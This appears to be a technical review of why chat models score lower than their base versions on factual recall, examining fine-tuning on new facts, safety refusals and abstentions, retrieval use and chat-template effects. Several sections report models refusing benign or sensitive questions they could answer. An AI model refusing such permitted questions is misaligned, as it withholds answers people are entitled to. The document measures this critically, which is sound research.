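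When fine-tuning included new facts of one type, recall of old facts of that type fell by roughly half. For example, accuracy on the birth years of people in the test set was 25.2% when the birth years in training were new, compared with 54.9% after training on known facts only. Accuracy on real questions from EntityQuestions also fell, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. Even a small number of new facts severely damaged recall if the training data contained no known facts of the same type, but the damage was much smaller if it did. The overall share of new facts is therefore a poor guide to the harm.

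Damage spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested variants of those questions on known people. Accuracy fell by 18.8 points on variants with similar wording and the same meaning, by 16.6 points on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on variants with different wording but the same meaning. Similar wording may also explain why the harm in the PaLM experiment reached unrelated kinds of fact, since short factual questions often share much of their wording.

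Similar wording alone can't explain the interference. Kaplan and colleagues used one question template for all their invented places, and a million random identifiers in that template did little harm. The invented people, by contrast, all had ordinary-looking names, much like those of the people in the test. The two results are consistent if interference depends on how the network represents the whole question, including the name and the words around it.

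Dang and colleagues also found that models trained on unknown facts attended less to the person's name when producing an answer. A final batch of known facts, 20% of the training data, brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. It also substantially improved recall of types of fact not in the batch. The batch couldn't have retaught those facts, so many of them must still have been in the weights.

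In longer answers, interference may show up as phrases copied from the wrong training example. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, had experts mark false or unhelpful phrases in answers from instruction-tuned Llama 2 models and look for their source in the tuning data. One model's answer about the largest and shortest words in English included material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The experts traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases to examples about similar concepts when all the weights had been tuned, and 13.9% of 500 when the tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on.

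The 87% depends on human judgement about which examples are similar, and a large dataset contains many possible matches. The contrast between the two methods is more convincing. Ghosh and colleagues found that LoRA mostly changed style and the openings of sentences and otherwise left the base model's predictions unchanged. LoRA may protect old facts mainly because it learns so little from the data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained with LoRA until the model had learned about 95% of the unknown facts, accuracy on the held-out facts fell to 83.4%, not far above the 78% from ordinary tuning.

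### Two ways to protect old facts

The simplest protection is to stop the model from learning new facts. The main layers of these models contain *attention* weights, which move information between tokens, and *feed-forward* weights, which process each token separately. Kaplan and colleagues tried training each kind alone. Their other remedy, self-distillation, trains all the weights and lets the model learn new facts. The table gives the results for the mixture of known and unknown facts.

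| Training | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The attention-only model learned to answer questions in the right format and reached 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones. One passage in the paper's appendix says that training the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting. The paper's figures contradict this, since training the whole block worked as well as training any of its parts.

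In self-distillation, a model learns from an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy as the *teacher*, and continued training the model itself, the *student*, on the full mixture. The loss was

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual next-token loss and

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \tau^2 \; \text{mean}_j \; \text{KL}\!\left(\text{softmax}(z_j^{\text{teacher}}/\tau) \,\big\|\, \text{softmax}(z_j^{\text{student}}/\tau)\right).$$

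Here $z_j$ is the list of scores for every possible token at position $j$, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. KL measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's. The temperature $\tau$ was 0.5, which sharpens both distributions, and the weight $\lambda$ was 1. The student can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the loss penalizes it for changing its other predictions more than necessary.

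Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well than self-distillation. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, it left forgetting near 10 points, about the same as ordinary tuning, unless the penalty was strong enough to interfere with learning. Such a penalty limits all changes, including those that don't threaten old facts. Self-distillation cut forgetting to about 3 points even when it covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position. It didn't help with 76 random tokens, so the benefit seems to come from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers.

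### What happens with ordinary instruction data

Developers don't make chat models by training on lists of isolated facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose answers contain facts only incidentally. They tested recall on 229 highly known facts like those in Alpaca. To check that the model was still learning to follow instructions, they had another language model compare the tuned model's answers after the fourth epoch with reference answers.

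| Training | Recall before tuning | Highest recall | Recall at the end | Answers preferred to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.1% | 86.9% | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 82.1% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention weights only | 81.7% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The base model's answers won about 39% of these comparisons, so all three methods improved it, attention-only training perhaps slightly less than the others.

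Standard tuning ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model, so most of the drop reversed an earlier gain from the same tuning. On 229 questions, 2.6 points is six answers, too few to show that the tuned model recalled less than its base. Self-distillation ended 3.1 points above the base model and attention-only training 4.3 points above. These differences are also small and come from single runs, though both methods ended well above standard tuning.

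The comparison with the base model also depends on the prompt. Highly known facts are defined as those the base model always gets right when the prompt contains solved examples, so its 82% here presumably reflects a prompt without them. With solved examples, as in most of the FACT-BENCH comparisons, the base model would probably have beaten all three tuned versions on these questions.

Learning new facts in fine-tuning could plausibly explain a gap of a few points between a base model and its chat version, like the typical one on FACT-BENCH. The Alpaca run may understate the effect, because it tested only the facts the model knew most securely, and accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell considerably more in the controlled experiments. A developer's instruction data can also be far larger than Alpaca's, as Olmo 3's was. But a large dataset does little such harm if training stops before the model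 has learned the new facts. None of these experiments measured how many unfamiliar facts a released chat model had learned during tuning.

Other evidence suggests that new facts are not the whole explanation. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took care to match Llama 3's instruction data to what the model already knew from pretraining. Yet Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model did much worse on PopQA than the Tülu 3 model built on the same base model. Olmo 3's PopQA score also fell during reinforcement learning, which introduces few new facts because the model trains on its own answers. Some of these lower scores could come from models declining to answer.

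## Does safety training remove knowledge or stop the model stating it?

A chat model may decline a question because of its topic (a *safety refusal*) or because it is unsure of the answer (an *abstention*). Many benchmarks count both as errors, so either can lower a model's score even if the model has lost no knowledge.

### How declining lowers a score

If a model declines a share $r$ of the questions and answers a share $a$ of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy is

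$$\text{overall} = (1 - r)\,a.$$

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Safety training then makes it decline 20 of them, whether or not it knows the answers, and changes nothing else. It now gets about 40 of the other 80 right. Its overall accuracy has fallen to about 40%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted is still about 50%.

Attempted accuracy has a flaw of its own, because it depends on which questions the model declines:

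| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Forgot nothing, declines at random | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| Forgot 10 facts, declines nothing | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Forgot 10 facts, declines 20 questions it would get wrong | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 50% |

A model that forgot nothing can get exactly the same scores as one that forgot ten facts but declined the questions about them. To tell them apart, a tester has to get answers to the declined questions, or compare the base and chat versions only on questions that both answered.

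The formula also shows how many questions a model would have to decline to account for a given gap. The typical tuned model in FACT-BENCH lost about 4 points from a base score of around 40%. If it declined questions at random, it would have to decline about 10% of them to lose that much, and Mistral-7B's instruct version would have to decline a third to account for its loss. Safety refusals seem unlikely to be that common, because safety training has little to do with questions about birthplaces, though abstentions could be more common. Neither refusals nor abstentions can explain the losses that Khan and colleagues found, because their test never required a model to write an answer.

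### Base models decline questions too

Some base models refuse about half of plainly harmful requests, while their chat versions refuse about nine in ten. One likely reason the base models refuse is that recent pretraining data contain answers written by chat models. This can't be the only reason, because the first LLaMA 7B also refused about half, and nearly all its pretraining data came from before ChatGPT. In at least some models, post-training seems to strengthen a tendency to refuse that they already learned in pretraining.

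The base and chat versions each refused only about 3% of harmless requests. Even if the base model would have answered every request the chat model refused, refusals at that rate would lower the chat model's score by only about one point on a test where it would otherwise score 40%. A high refusal rate on harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will decline ordinary factual questions.

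### Reading an answer that the model refuses to give

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2025, revised 2026), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues investigated whether a model still has an answer when it refuses to give one. They asked 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. The models had to answer for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, sometimes in the role of a citizen. Twenty-nine questions covered sensitive subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Another 47 were benign, such as how important family is, and the rest were in between.

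The accuracy score gives partial credit. If the model answers $\hat{y}$ and the country's survey average is $y$, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}},$$

where $y_{\max}$ and $y_{\min}$ are the ends of the answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 2 scores 0.67 if the survey average is 3.

A refusal contains no number to score, so Zahraei and colleagues used the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Even when a model is about to write "I cannot", it gives each number on the scale some probability. They kept only those numbers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%, and calculated the average answer. Suppose a model gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.2%, 0.2%, 1.2% and 0.4%. These rescale to 10%, 10%, 60% and 20%, for an average of 2.9, which scores 0.97 if the survey average is 3.

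The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The difference varied widely by model. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, refused sensitive questions 37.6 percentage points more often than benign ones. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones and had the highest accuracy on the sensitive ones. Parameter count did not predict the difference.

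The table shows how refusals and accuracy changed during Olmo 3 32B's post-training. The last column uses the formula above, with each refusal scored as zero.

| Stage | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of answers given | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.5% | 0.477 | 0.379 |
| Instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.543 |
| Preference tuning | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.545 |
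| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.429 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, but a benchmark that scores refusals as zero would have recorded a drop of about a fifth. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the model's PopQA score also fell at this stage. Declining alone could explain that fall if the model began to decline about 12% of the PopQA questions it had answered before. Counting the non-answers would show whether it did.

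The base model's 20.5% probably includes many replies that gave no number. Several early-stage models often gave no usable answer to benign questions as well as sensitive ones.

Accuracy on answered questions could also hold steady because the model refuses the questions it would get wrong. Zahraei and colleagues checked for this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by scoring only questions the model answered at all four stages. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference tuning.

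The refusal rates are somewhat too high. A small language model classified the replies, and when three people reviewed 500 that it had labelled as refusals, they found that 27.2% contained an answer. Some of these replies gave an estimate after a disclaimer that the model lacked the data. Correcting for such cases reduced the average difference in refusal rates between sensitive and benign questions only from 7.3 to 6.2 points across all 26 models, but from 20.5 to 1.9 points for one small Arabic model.

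### Do the refused answers show hidden knowledge?

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly suppresses cultural knowledge rather than erasing it. On 29 sensitive questions, the answers they read from refusals scored 0.718, while the answers the models gave freely scored 0.690. That gap is less than a tenth of a step on a four-point scale, and it disappeared when they used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions. They take this to mean that suppression affects only the topics that safety training targets most directly. That may be right, but a gap this small on 29 questions could also be due to chance.

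Even if the refused answers were only as accurate as the free ones, that would suggest the model keeps its preferred answer when it refuses, which supports the idea of suppression. But both scores may reflect little knowledge. A model that knows nothing about a country might spread its probability evenly over the options, which would put its average answer in the middle of the scale. That answer never scores below 0.5, and it scores 0.83 when the survey average is 3 out of 4. If refusing makes the probabilities more even, the score could rise without any hidden knowledge.

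Zahraei and colleagues also compared the full spread of probabilities with the spread of people's answers, and again the refused answers fitted better. This measure has a similar weakness, because people in any country disagree, so a model that spreads its probability across several options will often look more like a population than one that puts nearly all of it on a single answer. The researchers argue that a flaw in the measurement would also have produced a gap on benign questions, where they found no significant one. That makes it less likely that a flaw affects all questions equally, but models may spread their probability more widely when they refuse sensitive questions than when they refuse benign ones.

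A more direct test is whether a refused answer fits the country in the prompt better than other countries. In most models, it did so at chance or only slightly above it. Whatever the models held back therefore included little knowledge specific to one country.

The method is also noisy for individual questions. When Zahraei and colleagues reversed the numbering of the options for one version of Tülu 3 8B, a question's score changed by an average of 0.147, about five times the gap between refused and free answers. The changes went in both directions, so averaging removes much of the noise, but 29 questions is a small sample.

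Rewording the prompt provides better evidence. One version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, asked to answer as a Jordanian, refused to say whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Asked how an average Jordanian would respond, it answered 3 on a four-point scale, which matched the survey average. The model could have guessed that answer, but across all models, moving from the first person to the third cut refusals on sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6%, and the answers became more accurate. Zahraei and colleagues could also make models give or withhold answers by intervening inside the network. The models therefore withheld answers they could have given in at least some refusals, although the researchers accept that safety training may also partly erase knowledge.

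None of this transfers easily to encyclopaedic facts. A survey answer that is one step off on a four-point scale still gets two thirds of the credit, while a wrong birthplace gets none. A model can also use general knowledge to guess that few Egyptians think terrorism is justified, but not to guess where a little-known writer was born.

### When training on refusals lowers other scores

Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) found in *The Poison of Alignment* that safety training changed a model's scores on unrelated tests, which should not happen if it only stopped the model from discussing certain topics. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on conversations from a chat app combined with a public dataset, then repeated the training without the refusals and similar evasive answers, which had made up about a third of the data.

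| Benchmark | Base model | Tuned with refusals | Tuned without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH, reasoning tasks | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval, programming | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

Bekbayev and colleagues report that training on refusals made the model 4% to 33% worse, but those percentages are how much higher the model trained without refusals scored. Relative to that model's scores, the loss was 4% to 25%. The largest figure comes from HumanEval, where the two tuned models differed by only five of 164 problems.

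On MMLU, the model tuned with refusals scored almost the same as the base model, so refusals seem to have prevented an improvement rather than removed knowledge. The loss was clearer on DROP, where the model tuned with refusals scored 9 points below the base model, but tuning without refusals also lowered the score by 3.5 points. DROP tests how well a model uses a passage in the prompt, so the loss isn't evidence of forgotten facts.

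The experiment used one small model, and removing a third of the data changed the amount and variety of training as well as the number of refusals. Bekbayev and colleagues also noted that many of the refused requests were appropriate. A model trained on such examples might decline harmless benchmark questions, but the researchers did not count how often this happened.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses in a model trained to reason at length. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses from one of two datasets. SafeChain responses include a long chain of reasoning, while the reasoning in DirectRefusal is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

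| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then tuned on SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |
| Then tuned on DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered accuracy on mathematics and science problems by 7.09 points, and DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.91, leaving the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. These drops don't show that the model lost the ability to solve the problems. DirectRefusal trained it 5,000 times to replace its reasoning with one sentence. If it did the same on mathematics problems, its accuracy would fall even if it could still solve them. Huang and colleagues did not report how often the model refused the test questions or how long it reasoned about them.

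Other results suggest that the form of the safety data matters a lot. SafeChain's responses came from a DeepSeek model, and a related DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA, a difficult science test, while s1.1-32B lost 7. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning suffered more when the safety examples differed more from the model's own writing, and that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that using LoRA instead of tuning all the weights avoids the loss.

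Withheld knowledge can look like a mistake, as in one exchange that Huang and colleagues reproduce. Before safety training, s1.1-32B correctly gave the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. After training on SafeChain, it wrote that Spanish had no direct equivalent starting with the same letter, yet it mentioned a form of the word it had given before. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning had weakened. It may also have been avoiding the word, but a benchmark would count the false answer as an ordinary error rather than a refusal.

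The term *safety tax* has two meanings in this research. Huang and colleagues use it for reasoning accuracy lost through safety training, as does *SAVeR²* (2026), a later paper on training methods. Zahraei and colleagues use it for the difference in refusal rates between sensitive and benign questions. With $J$ for reasoning accuracy and $r$ for the refusal rate, the two definitions are

$$J_{\text{before}} - J_{\text{after}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_{\text{sensitive}} - r_{\text{benign}}.$$

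A model that refuses many sensitive questions but reasons as well as before has a large tax under the second definition and none under the first.

### What happens to factual recall without safety data

Unlike Bekbayev and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, Lambert and colleagues tested closed-book recall of short facts. They repeated the instruction tuning of Tülu 3 8B without its safety examples. The safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, but accuracy barely changed on PopQA (29.3% with the safety data, 29.5% without) or MMLU (62.1% and 62.0%). The DROP score was about 2 points higher with the safety data, the opposite of what Bekbayev and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Tülu 3's safety data included examples that taught the model not to refuse harmless requests.

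Safety data did have a side effect in a smaller experiment by Ettinger and colleagues. They added different kinds of examples to a mix of 100,000 and tuned OLMo 2 on each version. Safety examples raised MMLU from 50.0% to 51.7% but lowered the score on a programming test from 23.2% to 14.0%. Examples of following precise instructions lowered the programming score almost as much, to 14.6%, so the drop was not specific to refusals.

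The Tülu 3 experiment is the most direct evidence on how safety data affects factual recall, and it showed essentially no effect. The experiment covered only instruction tuning, whereas Zahraei and colleagues found that the gap in refusals between sensitive and benign questions kept growing in the later stages of the Tülu 3 family. But the finished Tülu 3 8B scored almost the same on PopQA as it had after instruction tuning, so those stages hardly changed its recall either.

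## Do chat models make worse use of documents in the prompt?

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model only has to find the answer and repeat it. This could help a chat model that recalls fewer facts than its base version. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) reported that base models beat their instruct versions at this task by 20% on average. Much of that lead seems to come from what the base models remember and from how the test scored non-answers. When the answer can only come from the prompt, most chat models trail their base versions by less, and a few do better.

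### Answering from retrieved passages

Cuconasu and colleagues tested the base and instruct versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all compressed to 4 bits per weight. They used 2,889 questions from Natural Questions and 11,313 from TriviaQA. For each question, a search program picked one to ten 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and the prompt listed the best match last, next to the question.

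The first of two instructions was to extract the answer from one of the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it. A reply counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over seven settings that ranged from one document to ten. Falcon's instruct version has no fixed template.

| Model | Natural Questions: base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, template | TriviaQA: base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, template |
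|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4 | 19.1 | 1.2 | 60.1 | 42.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 57.6 | 20.1 | 33.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 61.3 | 55.5 | 53.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 20.8 | 18.8 | – | 44.7 | 37.2 | – |

Without the template, Llama 2's instruct version trailed its base version by 9.23 points on Natural Questions and 17.88 on TriviaQA. Mistral's instruct version trailed by 5.83 points on TriviaQA but led by 2.49 on Natural Questions. That lead depended on the number of documents, as the base version scored higher with one (24.3% to 20.0%) and the instruct version scored higher with ten (34.8% to 28.9%).

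The largest gap between the base and instruct models, 37.5 points for Llama 3 on TriviaQA, is mostly due to a formatting failure. Given only a few documents and no template, the instruct model wrote random text and scored about 4%. With ten documents, it scored 58.6%, only 6.4 points below the base model.

Adding the template lowered the score in five of the six comparisons, and Llama 2 fell to 1.2% on Natural Questions. Poor reading can't explain a score that low, because the same model with the same template got 13.1% right with no documents. Cuconasu and colleagues found that templated models wrote long replies even when told to be brief. On Natural Questions, the researchers cut every reply off after 15 tokens, which leaves little room for an answer after an opening like "Based on the provided documents, the answer is". Llama 2 did much better on TriviaQA, where the limit was 50 tokens.

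The second instruction also asked for a "Proof", a passage from the documents that supports the answer, and included one solved example. With this instruction, the base version led for all four models on both datasets. Cuconasu and colleagues call these results even stronger, but without the template, the gaps shrank for both Llama models. Llama 2's gap fell to 3.4 points on Natural Questions and 9.2 on TriviaQA. The gap widened for Mistral, whose base version now led by 3.4 points on Natural Questions and 8.1 on TriviaQA.

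The templated versions did badly again. Llama 2 averaged 6.8% on Natural Questions and 13.2% on TriviaQA. Replies could now run to 200 tokens, so the length limit can't be the only problem. Its answers almost never appeared in the text it gave as proof, which suggests that it wasn't following the required format.

### Reading or remembering?

One test question asks who played the Penguin in the TV series *Batman*. A retrieved passage about the film *Batman Returns* names Danny DeVito, and mentions in brackets that Burgess Meredith played the part on television. The base Llama 2 answered "Burgess Meredith", while the instruct version with its template answered "Danny DeVito". The instruct model appears to have misread the passage, but the base model may have already known the answer rather than found it in the passage.

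The base Llama 2 must often have answered from memory. When the prompt contained one document, it included the answer to only 39% of the TriviaQA questions, yet the model got 56% right. So it answered at least 17% of all the questions correctly without help from the document. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have replied "NO-RES" to those questions and scored nothing for them.

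The instruct version followed the instruction more often than the base model, though not reliably. With one document, it replied "NO-RES" to about 30% of the questions whose document lacked the answer, while the base model rarely did. Cuconasu and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between accuracy and trustworthiness. When they repeated the test without the "NO-RES" option, Llama 2's gap fell from 9.2 to 4.2 points on Natural Questions and from 17.9 to 8.0 on TriviaQA, so the option to decline had caused more than half of it. The gaps for Mistral and Falcon changed by less than a point.

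Memory could account for the rest. With no documents in the prompt, the base Llama 2 led its instruct version by 8.7 points on Natural Questions and 18.2 on TriviaQA, almost the same as its lead with documents under the first instruction. The number of points the documents add is a better measure of how well a model reads them. The table below subtracts each model's closed-book score from its score with ten documents and no "NO-RES" option. No model used a template.

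| Model | Natural Questions: base | Instruct | TriviaQA: base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +6.6 | +11.8 | +8.7 | +20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | +6.9 | +4.0 | +9.4 | +36.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.4 | +16.1 | +7.2 | +14.1 |
| Falcon 7B | +6.0 | +7.2 | +4.4 | +10.6 |

The documents helped the instruct version more in seven of the eight comparisons. This doesn't prove that instruct models use documents better, because they got more questions wrong without them and so had more to gain. Llama 3's 36-point gain also partly reflects a low closed-book score, which was 25.5% without the template but 54.9% with it. Still, these results give little reason to think that the instruct models use documents worse than their base versions do. In an earlier experiment by the same group, where every prompt included a document with the answer, instruct models did slightly better than base models.

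The version that Cuconasu and colleagues published at a workshop in 2026 keeps the headline figure of 20%. The figure holds as a comparison of whole systems with these models and prompts, so someone who wanted the most correct answers, whatever their source, would often have done better with the base model. It is much weaker evidence about context use.

### Finding one hidden sentence

Memory is no help if the answer is an arbitrary sentence that the tester has hidden in the prompt. In a *needle-in-a-haystack* test, the tester inserts such a sentence, the needle, into a long unrelated text and asks the model about it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, a paper that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, used a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They scored the share of its keywords $K$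 that appeared in the first 100 tokens of the model's output:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{w \in K} \mathbb{1}(w \in \text{output}).$$

Wang and colleagues compared eight base models from five families, ranging from 7 to 27 billion parameters, with their official instruct versions. They ran 400 tests on each model, one for each combination of 20 text lengths and 20 positions of a sentence hidden in the text. They removed the line breaks around the sentence to make it harder to spot. They also supplied the opening words of the answer, so that a base model only had to continue them and a chat model had less room to answer in its own style.

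With the chat template, six of the eight instruct models scored 0.4 to 15.3 points below their base versions. The largest drop was from 100% to 84.7%. The other two scored higher than their base versions, and one of them, which has a 128,000-token context window, rose from 86.9% to 95.6%.

Removing the template raised recall in all eight instruct models. The one that had fallen to 84.7% rose to 99.3%, and no instruct model was then more than 2.8 points below its base. So the models could still find the sentence, but marking the text as a user's message made them worse at it. The loss of factual recall in Gemma 3 was different, because the tuned model did about equally badly in both formats.

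Some of the gaps are tiny. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, Wang and colleagues report 99.17% with the template and 99.75% without it. The paper plots these scores as error rates of 0.83% and 0.25%, which makes the difference look threefold, but it amounts to about two tests in 400. In a second table, which averages four wordings of the prompt, the score without the template is 99.40%, so the gap is no larger than the variation between wordings. The base version scored 98.94%, slightly less than the chat version with its template. The effect is much clearer in Llama 2 13B, where the base version scored 98.9% and the chat version scored 91.5% with the template and 96.1% without it.

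The losses are probably larger in ordinary use, where nobody writes the start of the answer for the model. When Wang and colleagues left out those opening words but kept the template, Llama 2 7B fell from 99.2% to 92.5%, and the worst model fell from 84.7% to 72.0%. Some of these extra failures may have occurred because a chat model, asked for the best thing to do somewhere, gave its own advice instead of quoting the text.

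### Does the template shift attention?

Wang and colleagues think the cause lies in attention. When a network produces a token, each *attention head* spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens and takes more information from those with more weight. The researchers looked at the head in a middle layer that gave the user's text the most weight when there was no template. They measured its total weight on the user's text and its total weight on the assistant's text just before the model produced the first word of its answer. At that point, the assistant's text was only the opening the researchers had supplied.

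In every model, adding the template moved weight from the user's text to the assistant's. Wang and colleagues leave out the weight on the template's own tokens and rescale the rest, so the shift isn't simply due to those tokens absorbing weight.

However, the shift alone doesn't make a model fail. It also appeared in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on texts of under 4,000 tokens, where those models found the sentence every time. A model may still give the sentence enough attention when the text is short, and miss it only when the text is long. The measurement also covers only one head in one layer, out of hundreds of heads in the network, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not fully explain the bias.

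They tested the idea by moving the attention back. In one head per layer, they multiplied the weight on everything other than the user's text by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then rescaled:

$$\hat{A}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{Z}\,A(x,y) & \text{if } y \in U \\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha}{Z}\,A(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $A(x,y)$ is the original weight from token $x$ to token $y$, $U$ is the set of user tokens, and $Z$ makes the new weights add up to 1. If a head puts 60% of its weight on the user's text and 40% elsewhere, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces the 40% to 20%, and rescaling then gives the user's text 75% and the rest 25%.

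Steering doesn't work with some fast implementations of attention, so Wang and colleagues could test it on only two Llama 2 chat models. The table shows scores in percent. For QuAC and DROP, an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

| Test | Chat model | Template | Template and steering | No template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence | Llama 2 7B | 99.17 | 99.35 | 99.75 |
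| Hidden sentence | Llama 2 13B | 92.07 | 93.75 | 95.78 |
| QuAC | Llama 2 7B | 22.20 | 22.20 | – |
| QuAC | Llama 2 13B | 18.60 | 19.00 | – |
| DROP | Llama 2 7B | 44.22 | 44.16 | – |
| DROP | Llama 2 13B | 46.20 | 45.84 | – |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, steering recovered a little under half of the performance lost with the template. Even this slightly overstates the benefit, because Wang and colleagues chose the best of six values of $\alpha$ on the hidden-sentence test itself. Steering had almost no effect on QuAC. They interpret the lower DROP scores as a side effect, since DROP needs arithmetic and sorting as well as retrieval, but losses of 0.06 and 0.36 points are too small to show that steering did any harm.

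The partial recovery fits the attention explanation but doesn't establish it. Extra attention to the text that holds the answer might help any model find it, whether or not the template had taken attention away. Steering the same heads without the template would have been a useful check. If that raised recall just as much, the improvement would be little evidence that the template takes attention away.

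### A marker for examples that need the prompt

If the template causes the shift, the model must have learned it from conversations in that format. Wang and colleagues suggest that it comes from training examples the model could answer without reading the prompt closely. Many such examples would teach the model that text in the user's turn matters less. In the final version, they say more firmly that the bias comes from replies that rely very little on the user's message.

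Two other results make this plausible. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (*Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, 2026) found that models tuned on examples with supporting text attended more strongly to the knowledge in the prompt. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (*Context-Parametric Inversion*, 2025) found that reliance on the prompt first rises during instruction tuning, then falls as tuning continues.

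To find the examples that do need the prompt, Wang and colleagues scored each reply by how much attention it paid to the user's messages. For the $m$-th reply $Y_m$ in a conversation, the score is

$$s(Y_m) = \frac{1}{|Y_m|} \sum_{y \in Y_m} \max_{h} \sum_{x \in X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_m} A_h(y,x),$$

where $X_1, \dots, X_m$ are the user's messages so far and $A_h$ is the attention of head $h$ in one middle layer. For every token of the reply, the formula takes the head that attends most to the user's text, and then averages over the reply. A score above 0.6 counted as context-dependent. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, passed this threshold, along with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM, two other public datasets.

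Wang and colleagues then added a special marker token to the end of each context-dependent instruction and tuned three base models on the modified data. The models could now learn to respond differently to prompts with and without the marker. At test time they added the marker to every question. Each cell below gives the score after ordinary tuning, then the score after tuning with the marker. MT-Bench measures general helpfulness on a 10-point scale, with GPT-4 as the judge.

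| Tuning data | Base model | Hidden sentence (%) | SQuAD (%) | DROP (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | TinyLlama 1.1B | 98.5 → 99.2 | 59.7 → 62.1 | 27.4 → 27.8 | 3.73 → 3.74 |
| ShareGPT | Llama 2 7B | 33.8 → 70.1 | 76.8 → 79.1 | 33.9 → 33.9 | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| ShareGPT | Llama 3 8B | 89.6 → 94.0 | 83.1 → 84.8 | 42.2 → 43.2 | 7.44 → 7.16 |
| UltraChat | TinyLlama 1.1B | 100 → 100 | 73.0 → 74.5 | 31.0 → 31.0 | 3.90 → 4.11 |
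| UltraChat | Llama 2 7B | 98.5 → 97.3 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 37.9 → 37.6 | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| UltraChat | Llama 3 8B | 100 → 100 | 85.1 → 86.3 | 51.0 → 50.2 | 7.24 → 6.85 |
| WizardLM | TinyLlama 1.1B | 92.5 → 99.3 | 60.5 → 63.4 | 27.5 → 28.4 | 4.28 → 4.30 |
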